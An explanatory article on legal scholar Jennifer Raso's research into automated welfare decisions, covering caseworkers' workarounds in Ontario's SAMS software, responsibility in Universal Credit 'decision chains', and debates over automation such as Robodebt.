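# Jennifer Raso and the study of automated welfare decisions

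## Who is Jennifer Raso, and what led to the study of automated welfare decisions?

Jennifer Raso is a Canadian legal scholar and an associate professor in the Faculty of Law at McGill University in Montreal. She works on administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions and how people can challenge them. In particular, she studies how that law and the judgement of officials are affected when software helps decide who receives public benefits. Much of her research concerns social assistance, or welfare, which is income support for people without other means. This research grew out of her doctoral fieldwork on Ontario Works, the province's social assistance program.

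Law students learn administrative law largely from court judgments, but most people encounter it at a counter, on the phone or through a website. Raso's chapter in the casebook *Administrative Law in Context* covers agencies such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and Service Canada, which handles many federal benefits. Officials there apply the law all day, yet courts rarely review their decisions, as Kent (2021) explains in *Prof. Jennifer Raso publishes work in latest edition of Administrative Law*. Anyone who studies only the judgments therefore sees a small and probably unusual sample of administrative decisions. Raso studies the rest, partly through ethnographic fieldwork, which means observing and interviewing people where they work.

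### The legal ideas, in one welfare decision

A statute may require a caseworker to decide whether a person on social assistance has made "reasonable efforts" to find a job. Raso gave this example when she spoke to the University of Alberta about a research grant, in Kent (2020), *Two UAlberta Law professors earn prestigious federal research grants*.

Suppose the person is a man with a bad back and no car who applied for four jobs last month. The statute doesn't specify how many applications are enough, so the caseworker has to decide what "reasonable" means in his case. She is a front-line worker, an official who deals directly with the public and applies the rules to individual cases. Her discretion is the room she has to choose between lawful outcomes. It doesn't let her refuse him because she dislikes him, but two careful caseworkers could reach different answers and both stay within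 the law.

Even if the legislature drafted more tightly and demanded ten applications a month, someone would still have to decide whether to count an application to a closed shop, or one for a warehouse job that the man could never do. Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law, argues in *The Inevitability of Discretion and Judgement in Front-Line Decision-Making* (2020) that no legislative text is ever truly clear, and that managers in public agencies are very bad at directing the people below them. He concludes that discretion is unavoidable and that the useful question is how officials should exercise it. On the blog Administrative Law Matters, Daly has also used Raso's Ontario research as evidence that front-line officials keep significant discretion even in a heavily automated welfare system.

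If the caseworker is inclined to cut the man's payments, she owes him a fair process, such as notice, a chance to respond and sometimes reasons. This legal duty is called procedural fairness, and how much process it requires depends on the decision. The BC Ombudsperson, who investigates complaints about public bodies in British Columbia, advises in a guide that good reasons identify the issue, the evidence and the rules, explain how the official applied the rules to the evidence, and state the result and any way to appeal it. The guide describes good practice in British Columbia rather than the law of Ontario, but going by it, the man might hope his letter would state that the caseworker counted four applications, which rule she used, and why his bad back made no difference.

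The book chapter *'Alert, Alive and Sensitive'*, on the duty to give reasons in Canadian public law, grounds that duty in dignity, rationality and respect. Raso has since complicated this account. In an abstract that Daly (2021) posted in the seminar notice *Jennifer Raso, Reasons and Justification*, she describes how the "reasons" for one Ontario welfare decision can be scattered across software, emails and paper files.

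The last concept is judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body's decision was lawful, fair and reasonable. Cases like the man's seldom reach a judge. If his did, the judge would ask whether the caseworker stayed within the statute, treated him fairly and reached a conclusion that the law and the facts could support, but not normally whether he deserves the money. If she failed on any of these, the judge would usually send the matter back for a new decision.

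### From the City of Toronto to McGill

Raso earned a law degree from the University of Victoria in British Columbia in 2007. She then articled (completed the supervised training required to qualify as a lawyer in Canada) and practised with the City of Toronto's Legal Services Division between 2008 and 2012, according to the University of Alberta's *UAlberta Law Announces Assistant Professor Appointment* (2017). She does not mention this job in the interviews where she explains how her welfare research began. It could have contributed, since municipalities deliver most of Ontario Works, but neither Alberta nor McGill describes the files she handled for the city.

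Raso then studied at the University of Toronto for an SJD, a research doctorate in law, on a federal doctoral scholarship. During these years she was also an editor of the *Journal of Law & Equality* and a junior fellow at the university's Centre for Criminology and Sociolegal Studies. Sociolegal research uses social science methods to examine law in practice, as her later fieldwork did.

In September 2016, while a doctoral candidate, Raso became the first winner of the Richard Hart Prize, for the best paper by an early career scholar at the Public Law Conference in Cambridge. The judges were two professors, David Feldman and Carol Harlow, and Lord Reed, then a justice of the United Kingdom Supreme Court. The University of Cambridge (2016) did not name the winning paper in its report. "Unity in the Eye of the Beholder?", an article Raso published later, is an obvious candidate because its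 title resembles the conference's theme, "The Unity of Public Law?", but the resemblance does not prove that it was the winning paper.

By April 2017 Raso was a visiting researcher at the Center for the Study of Law and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. She was then to take up a visiting fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research centre for law and technology, and she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of New South Wales in Sydney in 2017–2018. Alberta expected her to defend her doctorate in spring 2017, but her McGill University staff profile, *Jennifer Raso*, dates the degree to 2018. The profile does not give her thesis title or supervisor.

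Raso joined the University of Alberta as an assistant professor in July 2018. The Canadian Law and Society Association chose her article "Displacement as Regulation", on software and caseworkers in Ontario Works, as the best English-language article published in its journal in 2017. The University of Alberta's *Jennifer Raso's Analysis of How Software and Human Decision Makers Interact* (2019) names the winning article, and McGill dates the award to 2018. While at Alberta, Raso began to publish on artificial intelligence and administrative law.

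Raso moved to McGill on 1 August 2022, again as an assistant professor. Raso's promotion to associate professor with tenure took effect on 1 June 2025, although the faculty did not announce it until July 2026, in McGill University's *Jeffrey Kennedy and Jennifer Raso promoted to associate professor with tenure* (2026). Some McGill pages still show the old rank.

Raso won a third prize in 2025, the Canadian Association of Law Teachers' Scholarly Paper Award, which is open to scholars in the first seven years of an academic appointment. The winning article is about Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit, and who is responsible for decisions within it. Raso wrote it with Victoria Adelmant, who directs a project on the digital welfare state and human rights at New York University. The prize committee liked that the article poses questions for public law scholars and avoids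 "simplistic solutions", as McGill University reported in *Jennifer Raso wins CALT Scholarly Paper award* (2025).

Raso's teaching has shifted along with the research. In 2022 Raso taught two courses at McGill, Administrative Process and Poverty and the Law. By 2024 Raso had added a third, on science, technology and law, according to the contributor notes in *Keywords of the Datafied State*, a collection from the American research institute Data & Society. Raso and Adelmant wrote the collection's entry on bureaucracy. Raso's 2026 course list includes Regulating AI.

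Raso also sits on the leadership group of the McGill Collaborative for AI and Society (McCAIS), which McGill University set up to study the effects of AI on society and develop evidence-based practices for using it responsibly. She is the law faculty's member of the ten-person group, whose other members come from fields including music, dentistry and engineering, according to McGill University's *McCAIS Leadership Group*. Outside McGill, she co-convenes a group on global data law within ICON-S, the International Society of Public Law, and she has advised three research projects on digital government, two in the United Kingdom and one in Denmark and Norway.

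### How software came into the research

Raso went to Ontario to study discretion, or how caseworkers interpret welfare law when it leaves them a choice. By her own account, she did not set out to study software. When she arrived at McGill University, she said in an interview for its *Meet our new professors* that she had always been interested in how laws are "brought to life in everyday settings", such as filing taxes or crossing a border.

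During Raso's fieldwork in Ontario, caseworkers were getting used to new case management software, the Social Assistance Management System (SAMS), which the province had introduced in November 2014. Raso told the University of Alberta in 2019 that it "quickly became clear" that the new system made it very hard for caseworkers to use their discretion in their clients' favour. In the interview about her grant a year later, she again traced the discovery to this fieldwork.

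Both statements were made several years after the event, in news items that a university wrote about a member of its own staff, and people do tidy up their intellectual histories. But the reference list of Raso's article *Displacement as Regulation* (2017) offers some independent support. Most of the scholarship in it concerns discretion, welfare and life inside public agencies, including Kenneth Culp Davis's *Discretionary Justice* (1969) and Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a classic on front-line workers. For the software, Raso relies heavily on practical documents: a report by Ontario's auditor general, a consultancy's review, a newspaper story and an IBM product page. This is roughly what one would expect from a scholar of discretion who came across a computer system in her research. The list also includes a 2004 article by Lorne Sossin on call centres, intake scripts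 and database fields in social assistance, so Raso was not the first Canadian lawyer to study this subject.

When the University of Alberta announced Raso's appointment in 2017, it quoted her on new technologies that were "making legal decisions" in policing, social assistance and border control. She wanted students to ask who, or what, makes law in these settings, and what fairness, reasonableness and responsibility would then mean. These are ordinary standards of administrative law, which lawyers developed with human officials in mind.

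By 2022 Raso had turned her attention to interfaces, the websites, apps, kiosks and telephone menus through which people now deal with government. She told McGill University that an official no longer hears the whole story because an online form or a menu has already filtered it. If the man with the bad back has to use a form with a box for the number of applications but nowhere to mention his health, the caseworker may never learn the most important fact, however fair-minded she is.

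Raso also said in that interview that government agencies, despite their reputation for being slow, are sometimes the first to adopt a new technology. Computerized data management in welfare programs is an early example, which helps to explain why welfare is a good place to study automated decisions. Automated decision-making in her research is therefore broader than artificial intelligence and covers any use of software to make, or help make, a decision about a person. A database with compulsory fields can qualify, even without machine learning.

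### From caseworkers to coders

Raso then turned to the people who build the systems. In 2020 the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada, the federal funder for these disciplines, awarded Raso an Insight Development Grant, which supports early-stage research, for a project titled "Shifting Front Lines in the Digital Welfare State ...". The project's central idea is that the meaning of a welfare law may change when programmers convert its text into an algorithm. Raso told Kent that the law's flexibility, and with it the space to consider each person's circumstances, "may disappear".

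The "reasonable efforts" rule shows how this could happen. A programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, and a minimum number of applications is the easy choice. The programmer then settles for everybody a question that a caseworker used to settle person by person, without ever meeting the man with the bad back. A fixed number does treat people alike, and a claimant can check it. The programmer could also add a box in which the caseworker records her own judgement. Raso is therefore right to say "may", because whether flexibility survives depends on programmers' choices, and finding out requires examining the systems they build.

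Researchers have long studied how caseworkers use discretion, Raso said, but "we know very little about the technicians who transform laws into code." She planned to work with research assistants from law and sociology to observe and interview coders in Alberta and Ontario, where governments were already digitizing social assistance. It is harder to trace what the coders told her, if the fieldwork went ahead as planned. McGill University's 2026 promotion notice lists the project among those Raso has led but does not connect any publication to it. The worry about code is plausible, but for now it rests more on the reasoning above and on what caseworkers experienced than on evidence from programmers.

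The same notice mentions a second study, funded by Quebec's public funder for research on society and culture. "The Norms in Forms", as it is titled for short, examines how hard it can be for people to be heard in a welfare system that runs on digital tools. The study connects the interest in interfaces back to procedural fairness, since a chance to respond is worth little to a claimant if the form has no room for the answer.

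## What did the Ontario welfare study find about software and caseworkers?

Raso found that Ontario's caseworkers kept their discretion under SAMS, the case management software, but that the software made it harder to use and much harder for anyone else to see. Caseworkers learned which entries produced which payments, and they could choose entries to get the result they thought a client should have. Raso reported this in *Displacement as Regulation*, the prize-winning article based on her doctoral fieldwork.

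Raso interviewed 25 front-line workers who had volunteered, from five offices across two municipalities in southern Ontario. The interviews lasted two hours on average. Raso also observed the offices and studied documents. These methods suit a question about how people do their jobs, because a database shows what a caseworker typed but not why. They are less suited to measuring how often something happens.

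### Ontario Works before SAMS

Ontario Works gives people in temporary financial need an allowance for basic living costs and another for shelter. In 2008–09 the two allowances totalled at most $572 a month for a single person. Recipients normally have to look for work or prepare for it. They can also claim extra money for particular needs, such as moving home, a special diet or starting a job, and someone has to judge whether the need is real.

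At that time the province paid 80% of the benefits, but municipalities and First Nations ran the offices that decided who got them. The Auditor General of Ontario (2009) found that offices often paid for a move or a course without any evidence that it had happened. The offices that the auditors visited seldom checked a new applicant's income and assets with outside bodies such as the tax agency. Spending on special diets had risen from $5 million to more than $67 million a year. When one local office reviewed about 1,000 of its special diet applications, it found that one doctor had approved almost a fifth of them and had diagnosed coeliac disease in 99% of those. Unrecovered overpayments had reached $600 million.

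Raso thinks the auditor was worried that caseworkers were too generous, but the auditor mostly wrote about missing checks and paperwork. Some of the generosity also came from blanket rules rather than caseworkers' judgement. Several municipalities automatically paid $100 a month for employment expenses to everyone who signed an agreement to take part in job-related activities. One of them spent more than $19 million this way in 2008.

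The auditor also criticized the software of the time, which Ontario had introduced in 2002. Five years before SAMS arrived, municipalities told the auditors that they had developed about 150 workarounds for the software's limitations. The software flagged which recipients staff should recheck first for eligibility, but none of the three municipalities the auditors visited used those flags as the province intended.

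Raso connects the new system to the auditor's concern about spending. The Auditor General of Ontario's *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System* (2015) attributes the change to the province's view that the old system was outdated and at high risk of failure. The two explanations are compatible, since the 2009 audit had criticized both the payments and the technology behind them.

### How data entry became a decision

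SAMS replaced the old system overnight in November 2014. About 11,000 staff had to use it, some for Ontario Works and others for the province's disability benefits.

A caseworker entered facts about the client, such as address, rent, income and family members. SAMS applied its programmed rules to these entries to determine whether the client was eligible. It then calculated each benefit, added up the amounts, issued the payment and generated a letter to the client. If the entries changed later, SAMS could recalculate a past month and turn the difference into a debt.

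The caseworker might never type an explicit decision, because the software produced the result from the facts she entered and the rules programmers had written. Raso argues that such technologies may turn caseworkers into data entry clerks. They may also give clients less than the law allows, because a caseworker who finds a lawful way to help still has to get the software to issue the payment.

Raso found several places where SAMS was narrower than the law. It allowed only one supplementary payment in 24 hours, even if a client had two genuine needs on the same day. It made caseworkers choose from menus even when none of the options fitted. It also wrongly linked people into households. Ontario Works counts the income of the whole family, so if SAMS treats two flatmates as a couple, one man's wages can eliminate the other's benefit.

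One client in the study needed a white shirt, and the caseworker had to find a benefit that would cover it. Suppose the client needed the shirt for a new job. Under the 2009 rules, Ontario Works had a benefit for starting work that could cover clothing, worth up to $253 once every 12 months. If the client had already used it that year, the caseworker would have to look for another category. If the caseworker had already paid for the client's bus fare that morning as a supplementary payment, the 24-hour limit could delay the shirt under any category, which would be a problem if the job started the next day.

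### How caseworkers responded

Some caseworkers entered placeholder data to fill compulsory fields, a practice the auditors also saw when they visited offices in 2015. SAMS required the name of a school for every child in a family, including children too young for school, so caseworkers typed "fake school". They also made up addresses for homeless clients. Without these entries, SAMS would not have accepted applications that the law permitted.

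Caseworkers also recategorized needs. If the most natural label for an expense produced no payment, they looked for one that did. For the white shirt, a caseworker might enter a general employment expense rather than the cost of starting a job. Both descriptions could be reasonable, and choosing between them takes knowledge of the client, the rules and the software.

The third response was to shift dates. Suppose a client received $400 for rent this month and then told the caseworker that the rent had fallen to $300. If the caseworker enters the lower rent from the start of this month, SAMS records a $100 overpayment. If she enters it from the start of next month, SAMS records no overpayment and the client owes nothing. Next month's payment is $300 either way.

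A debt of $100 is a lot for someone on social assistance. In 2009, offices generally recovered overpayments by taking 5% of a recipient's monthly benefits. A single person on the maximum of $572 would have lost almost $29 a month and needed four months to clear the debt, perhaps without ever learning that it depended on a date.

Raso's interviewees described such practices as ways to "manipulate the system", and their colleagues knew about them. Raso emphasizes the expertise with which caseworkers translated a client's circumstances into entries that produced a decision closer to their own view of the client's needs and of welfare law.

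But these practices are not all discretion in the legal sense. A caseworker who picks between two reasonable categories is using discretion, while one who types "fake school" for a baby is only working around a defective form. If a client's rent dropped on the first of this month and the rules make the client repay the difference, a later date is false. The caseworker may have good reasons for entering it, including kindness, but the law doesn't give her that choice.

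### Faulty software and hidden decisions

SAMS was also badly broken, which makes the study's findings harder to interpret. By July 2015 the province had found 2,353 serious defects, including about 737 that it knew of before the launch. The auditor attributed the problems to faulty programming and to errors in the client data that consultants had converted from the old system. The province had not tested 16% of the system's functions before the launch, and one in eight of those it did test had failed.

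SAMS recorded a $2,900 overpayment that one client had never received, then deducted $32 a month to recover it. It also printed a dead child's name on a drug card, which the parent received in the post. By October 2015, the auditor had counted about $140 million in calculation errors, made up of $89 million in potential overpayments and $51 million in potential underpayments.

The $140 million is a potential figure because caseworkers had already corrected some of these errors by hand, and nobody knew how many. In one early episode, SAMS queued up $20 million in overpayments but only $382,000 went out, according to Global News' *No one disciplined for Ontario SAMS problems that cost $52M to fix*. The $140 million therefore reflects how badly SAMS calculated, and what clients actually gained or lost may have been quite different.

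Caseworkers spent much of their time on these corrections. The province gave them 27 official workarounds at the launch and added 59 more by the end of December 2014. One of them took 34 steps to restore benefits to clients whom SAMS had wrongly found ineligible. In two offices that kept count, client appointments fell by 47% and 42% between May 2014 and May 2015, and caseworkers mostly blamed SAMS. CUPE's *SAMS workers’ survey charts decline in service quality for social assistance recipients* reported that 97% of respondents, all Ontario Works staff, said the system's design left them less time to plan with clients face to face. A union's survey of its own members is weaker evidence than the appointment records, but both suggest that caseworkers had less time for clients.

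Caseworkers therefore used many workarounds to make SAMS produce the answer the rules already required, not to act on their own view of what a client deserved. The audit confirms Raso's account of caseworkers working around the software, but it doesn't show how much of this was discretion and how much was correcting the software's errors.

Raso concludes that SAMS hid discretion from managers, auditors and recipients. A manager who opened the rent file would find a valid date and a matching payment. An auditor might find the file in perfect order, since the software had accepted every entry. The recipient would get an automatic letter with the result but not the caseworker's thinking, a problem Raso took up again in her later article on reasons for decisions.

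This conclusion needs some qualification for auditors. They learned about "fake school" when they visited offices and spoke to caseworkers, and they could also trace some practices in the payment data. When SAMS miscalculated a client's benefits, a caseworker could enter the right total as an "undefined benefit", which left no record of what the money was for. The province meant this as a last resort. By the end of July 2015, caseworkers had used it almost half a million times to pay out about $130 million, or roughly $260 each time.

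The auditors could see that caseworkers were bypassing SAMS on a huge scale. But they could not tell whether a particular payment made this way covered rent or heating, or why the caseworker had chosen that amount. Raso's point therefore holds for individual decisions, but not for the general practice.

### The case for control

The province had good reasons to want fewer private arrangements of this kind. If two people have the same rent and the same change in circumstances, it is hard to justify giving only one of them a debt because they have different caseworkers. A caseworker who can quietly choose a date that helps a client can also choose one that harms them. The client would find it hard to notice either choice, and the practice gives clients no right to the helpful one.

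Records that show who paid what, and why, protect both recipients and taxpayers. When the auditors finished their work in 2015, caseworkers could still change the benefits or bank account number in any of about 900,000 client files, although the province believed it had fixed this. One small municipality compared its bank records with those in SAMS and could not account for $18,000. The money may have gone to the right people, but nobody could prove it.

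Raso replies that the legislation itself left conflicting aims unresolved. The Ontario Works Act is supposed to serve people who need assistance and also to be accountable to taxpayers. It promotes self-reliance through work while providing for people who may not find any. Caseworkers have to decide which aim gives way in individual cases. On this view, software that enforces strict consistency settles the conflict in one direction without a public decision by the legislature, rather than applying a settled policy more faithfully.

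This reply is strong where the rules call for judgement, as with "reasonable efforts" to find work or the need for a white shirt, but weaker on the rent example. Conflicting purposes may explain why a caseworker wants to spare the client a debt, but they don't make it uncertain when the rent fell. If the rule on overpayments is too harsh, the province could change it for everyone or openly let caseworkers waive small debts. Caseworkers already had a similar power in 2009, when they could postpone recovering an overpayment without a supervisor's approval. They were supposed to record their reasons, but the auditor found that they often didn't.

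Stephanie Baker Collins, a social work scholar at McMaster University, supports the first part of Raso's reply. *The Space in the Rules* (Baker Collins, 2015) examines what Ontario Works case managers thought about discretion and how they dealt with complex and contradictory policy directives. She argues that in such a restrictive program, applying policy strictly may conflict with giving people access to services. The article appeared only seven months after SAMS launched, so the research probably predates the software. If so, the conflict was already in the rules, and SAMS made it harder for caseworkers to manage.

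A second article looks at the values that case managers bring to the job. Officially, their job is to move people from assistance into employment. Baker Collins (2016), in *Value Discretion in a People-Changing Environment*, found that they took "the long view", working with recipients over time from assessment through crises to the work requirements. But helping someone change their life is often not the fastest way to get them a job. A case manager who gives the man with the bad back time to retrain may serve the aim of self-reliance and still look slow if her office measures how quickly people find work.

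Raso's book chapter *The In-Between Space of Administrative Justice* (2020) treats reconciling competing norms as part of front-line workers' ordinary work. The caseworkers in the SAMS study had to answer to the statute, provincial directives, their managers and their clients all at once, and the software added another demand to reconcile with these. This makes it harder to see them as simply resisting the software.

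SAMS did not solve the province's control problem either. In 2018 the auditor general found that Ontario still did not consistently ensure that only eligible people received support (Loriggio and Jeffords, 2018, *Social assistance costs ballooned under Liberals, auditor says in report*). Uncollected overpayments stood at $730 million, about a fifth more than in 2009, while the number of cases had grown by almost a quarter. The province did not track what caused the overpayments, so it could not tell how many came from recipients failing to report income, from caseworkers' mistakes or from the software.

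### The limits of the study

Raso studied five Ontario Works offices, a small sample of the 238 municipal offices the program had in 2015. Her interviewees were volunteers, and caseworkers who were proud of getting around the software may have been keener to talk than colleagues who followed its instructions. Others may have kept their boldest workarounds to themselves. The study shows how caseworkers could steer SAMS, but it can't be used to estimate what share of decisions they steered or how much money was involved.

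The study also relies on caseworkers' own accounts of what they did for clients. Caseworkers described making entries that brought a decision closer to their view of a client's needs, but the client might have disagreed with that view. Interviewing recipients could have tested this, as could comparing similar cases handled by different caseworkers, although the hidden choices Raso describes would make such cases hard to find in the records.

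Raso met caseworkers while they were still getting used to SAMS, and some of its limits came from defects that the province later fixed. By 30 May 2017, four weeks before her article appeared online, the province had installed three major upgrades, spent about $294 million on the system and fully carried out eight of the 12 actions that the auditor had recommended, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System* (2017). A caseworker today may not meet the same obstacles, though a compulsory menu can be a nuisance even when it works as designed.

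Ontario has since added other tools, including a Common Assessment Tool for employment services. Raso's interviews came before that tool, so they can't show whether caseworkers have learned to steer its results too.

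## Who is responsible when a benefit decision is spread across people and systems?

In the Ontario study, Raso could identify someone who had shaped the decision, because a caseworker chose what to enter in SAMS. Many benefit decisions have no such person. An employer reports a wage, a tax office stores it and a program does the calculation, but the official the claimant eventually reaches by phone has done none of this. In later work, Raso asks who is responsible for the result.

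Raso's focus widened gradually. In *Past, Future, and Present*, a 2018 talk for a public law conference, Raso described officials and software as making decisions together, with government databases standing in for a person's past. *Administrative Law in the Digital World* (2023), a chapter Raso wrote with Daly and Joe Tomlinson, compares digital technology to the growth of the welfare state and privatization, both of which forced administrative lawyers to rethink their field. Raso then wrote two pieces with Adelmant about whole digital programs.

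### Where the work goes

Governments have often bought technology hoping to get rid of bureaucracy. Raso and Adelmant argue in *Bureaucracy* (2024) that digital systems move human work elsewhere rather than eliminate it. When personal computers reached government offices about 50 years ago, officials no longer needed clerks and librarians to fetch records, but somebody still had to enter the data and maintain the software. Today, people outside government may do this work.

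Raso and Adelmant divide these people and systems into three roles. Data providers, who in a benefit claim include the claimant and her employer, supply the facts. Co-deciders shape the outcome. At a border, a fingerprint scanner and an official together determine whether a print is acceptable and whether to trust it over the traveller's account. System designers, such as programmers and data analysts, build the tools and so determine what everyone else can enter and see. The roles can overlap. When an Ontario caseworker entered a client's rent, she provided data, and by choosing the date she also decided part of the result.

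Raso had already written about implementing such systems in the handbook chapter *Implementing Digitalisation in an Administrative Justice Context* (2022). Software teams commonly build the simple case first, in which every record matches and every answer fits a box, and deal with awkward cases later. This is a sensible way to write software, but a claimant who has three employers or shares the care of a child may be an awkward case, and she needs the money as soon as everyone else does.

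Many designers also work for private companies, whose accountability Adelmant and Tomlinson (2023) examine in *Who builds digital government*. Raso and Adelmant add that contractors often leave after a short time and, unlike civil servants, take no oath to serve the public.

### One Universal Credit claim

Universal Credit combines six older benefits and tax credits into one monthly payment. It has more than six million claimants and costs over £50 billion a year, according to *Administrative Fairness in the Digital Welfare State* (2024).

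Suppose a woman with a part-time job in a shop makes a claim. She fills in a form and verifies her identity online. Her account then opens with a to-do list that includes booking an interview, where she first meets an official. After that, she communicates with the Department for Work and Pensions mainly through an online journal. Software writes many of the messages she receives, staff in service centres around the country write others, and her caseworker writes some.

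She also has to accept a "claimant commitment", which records what she must do to look for work and to keep the department informed. She normally accepts it through the to-do list, and the department's guidance gives her seven days. In 2022 the department refused 6% of claims because the claimant had not accepted a commitment, according to *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity. One man attended the meeting about his commitment but lost his phone and missed the message asking him to accept it. A lone parent who couldn't get into her account rang the department twice, and neither official offered to let her accept by phone.

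Welfare advisers, who mostly see claims that have gone wrong, reported these two cases. The 6% figure is stronger evidence because it comes from the department's answer to a freedom of information request. It shows that a missed step on a website can be enough to lose a claim, but not how many of those people were otherwise entitled to the money. Some may have changed their minds about claiming.

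Once the woman's claim succeeds, the software works out her payment each month. It takes her wages from the reports her employer sends to the tax office, HM Revenue and Customs. CPAG points out that officials still make many other decisions by hand. Some of these officials have the title "decision maker" but don't normally deal with claimants.

### A wrong wage entry

Suppose the woman earns £900 one month, but a payroll clerk at the shop's head office reports £1,900. Universal Credit normally falls by 55p for each extra pound of earnings. The software therefore pays her £550 too little, or nothing if she was due less than that.

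The clerk may not know that the woman claims Universal Credit. The tax office has received a wage figure that looks ordinary, and her caseworker, if he checks, finds a payment that matches the reported earnings. She is probably the first to notice the mistake, because she knows what the shop paid her, but she can't change the entry.

The welfare department's staff cannot either, because the data belongs to a reporting system between employers and the tax office. Raso and Adelmant add that staff generally do not understand how the automated system calculates payments and feel inadequately trained for the digital service. Their source is a 2019 blog post about former jobcentre staff, so training may have improved since.

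However, the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 allow the department to set aside wage data it considers incorrect and decide the claimant's earnings itself. The woman can therefore get the right payment without waiting for the shop, if she finds an official who will look at her payslips. The tax office's record stays wrong until the shop corrects it.

Even a successful correction can be hard to follow. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2024) explains that when the department changes an award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one in the claimant's account. Unless the woman saved the old statement, she can't compare the two amounts or show an adviser what went wrong.

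A payment can be wrong even when nobody has entered a false figure. Carer's allowance is a separate benefit for people who look after a severely disabled person. An adviser told CPAG that the department deducts this allowance from a claimant's Universal Credit but does not add the extra amount for carers, because the claimant hasn't told it that she is one. Yet the department already knows she is a carer, since it is deducting her carer's allowance.

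### Decision chains and disempowerment

In *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, Adelmant and Raso (2025) call this kind of arrangement a decision chain. Each person, organization or system in the chain is responsible for one component of the decision, such as entering or interpreting data. The article draws on scholarship in public administration, sociolegal studies and public law and illustrates its argument with Universal Credit, so it is a different kind of work from the Ontario fieldwork.

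The argument starts from how responsibility is divided along a chain of people and systems. In the shop worker's case, the clerk is responsible for the wage report, the designers for the calculation and the department for the award, so each could truthfully say that someone else did the rest.

A chain of people and systems also draws private companies and landlords into public decisions. Adelmant and Raso call this "publicising" them. In an ordinary privatization, a company knowingly takes on a public task from the government. A shop that employs a benefit claimant hasn't agreed to do this, yet its payroll entry largely determines what the state pays that worker.

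Employers and landlords supplied payslips and rent letters as evidence for benefit claims long before Universal Credit. An official used to read the payslip and could ask about a strange figure before using it, but now the figure can go straight into the calculation.

The third effect is bureaucratic disempowerment, Adelmant and Raso's term for the way a chain makes it difficult for everyone in it to recognize and correct errors. Some participants, perhaps including the payroll clerk, don't know they are part of a decision. The term builds on Lipsky's "bureaucratic disentitlement", in which people lose benefits through obscure administrative routines rather than open cuts. Adelmant and Raso's version includes officials among those who lose power. A caseworker may believe the woman and want to help her but be unable to change the entry that caused the trouble.

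The difficulty is tracing how the wrong number got into the calculation that cut the woman's payment, and finding out who can remove it. This differs from the "black box" problem, the usual complaint that nobody can understand how an algorithm works, because a competent programmer could explain this calculation in a minute.

The article also reworks the idea of administrative burden, meaning the time, effort and stress of dealing with government. In a chain of people and systems, employers and others who must supply data carry some of this burden too, but claimants have the most to lose. A shop loses nothing when its clerk mistypes a claimant's wage, so it has little reason to hurry with a correction. Bennett and Currie (2024), in *Universal Credit*, analysed interviews with 44 recipients and found burdens of time, money and emotion. One claimant, whose payments had only recently become stable,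 told Human Rights Watch that she was "always on eggshells" in case the problem came back.

### The case for automation

The British government built Universal Credit this way to simplify access to benefits and cut administrative costs, according to Human Rights Watch. Bennett and Currie also quote the department's aim in 2010 to "minimise opportunities for error or fraud". Because of the link to the tax office, most employees don't have to report their wages every month, and claimants can't understate them so easily. The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, says digital delivery helped the system adapt well to increased pressure.

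Automation can also reach people who would never have applied. In Norway, software identifies families in government databases and pays them child benefit, and Raso and Adelmant report that neither claimants nor caseworkers have any role in the process. A parent with a newborn can't lose the money by forgetting a form. But the system doesn't cover everyone. Raso and Adelmant cite an article by Karl Kristian Larsson subtitled "When Government Automation Covers Some, but Not All Citizens".

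Some English councils have tried something similar for free school meals, matching records to find entitled children who are not registered. *Improving access to free school meals*, an evaluation of these schemes, found that the matching required a lot of persuasion. One council officer said the main barrier was the council's own benefits team, which believed, despite data to the contrary, that every entitled child was already registered. Other participants struggled to get Universal Credit data from the department. This supports the argument about displaced work, but the work fell on council staff rather than parents, which is surely an improvement.

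Raso and Adelmant reply that automation may only postpone the burden on claimants. The government may later question a past payment to someone who never filled in a form, based on data from an employer, landlord or doctor. It then expects her to disprove a debt, often without telling her enough about why it suspects one. They cite the debt notices that governments in Australia and the United States generated automatically from tax and benefits data. Many of those notices were wrong.

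The Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in six months, lost his job and lived on benefits for the other six. His income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits, although he earned nothing. To prove this, he needs old payslips, perhaps from an employer that no longer exists.

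The reply is convincing about Robodebt but not about automation in general. A public register records a birth well because it is a single event, but a yearly income figure doesn't contain the fortnightly earnings that the Australian scheme needed. A government can also pay benefits automatically and still have an official check a suspected debt before anyone receives a notice. Universal Credit is a better example of a decision chain, because it was fairly clear who was responsible for Robodebt. Although the scheme used data from several places, the government chose to average the income and send the notices.

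Canada's visitor visa system falls in between. A tool sorts tourist applications from Chinese and Indian citizens and automatically approves those with "low-risk" characteristics, while officials review the rest. Raso and Adelmant observe that access to a human being is a privilege for Universal Credit claimants, who struggle to get it, whereas the lucky visa applicants never need it. The sorting could benefit everyone if it gave officials more time for difficult files. But officials who receive only the files the tool did not approve may start out suspicious, and refused applicants will find it hard to tell whether that suspicion affected the decision.

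### Finding someone to hold responsible

The usual ways of challenging a decision rest on the assumption that somebody identifiable made it. In an internal review, a senior official re-examines a junior colleague's decision. The review does not cover the contractor who designed the software, even if the design affected the result. A person who goes to a court or another outside body normally has to name a ministry or a senior official. Raso and Adelmant explain that this choice determines the scope of the review and who must carry out any remedy. They conclude that digital systems make it "nearly impossible" for the public, and even for lawyers, to name the right entities, and that the whole network arguably ought to be reviewed.

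This is too strong for an ordinary dispute about Universal Credit. The department must make a formal decision on every claim, and it can change an award only by making a new decision, which the claimant can challenge. The shop worker therefore knows to dispute her award with the department, and she doesn't need to involve the payroll clerk.

However, CPAG explains that a finding on a single point, which lawyers call a determination, can't be challenged until it forms part of a formal decision. If her wages are such a point, she has to wait until the wrong figure leads to a wrong award. Even if she wins, the error may recur, because the department can correct her payment for March and the shop can send the same wrong figure in April. Raso and Adelmant's argument is strongest here, since a challenge to one award doesn't necessarily fix the process that produced it.

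Adelmant and Raso present their findings as questions for public law rather than a plan for reform, but some problems could be fixed without a new theory of responsibility. For example, the department could keep every version of a payment statement so that claimants and their advisers could see which figure had changed, though getting the employer to correct it would still be a separate step.

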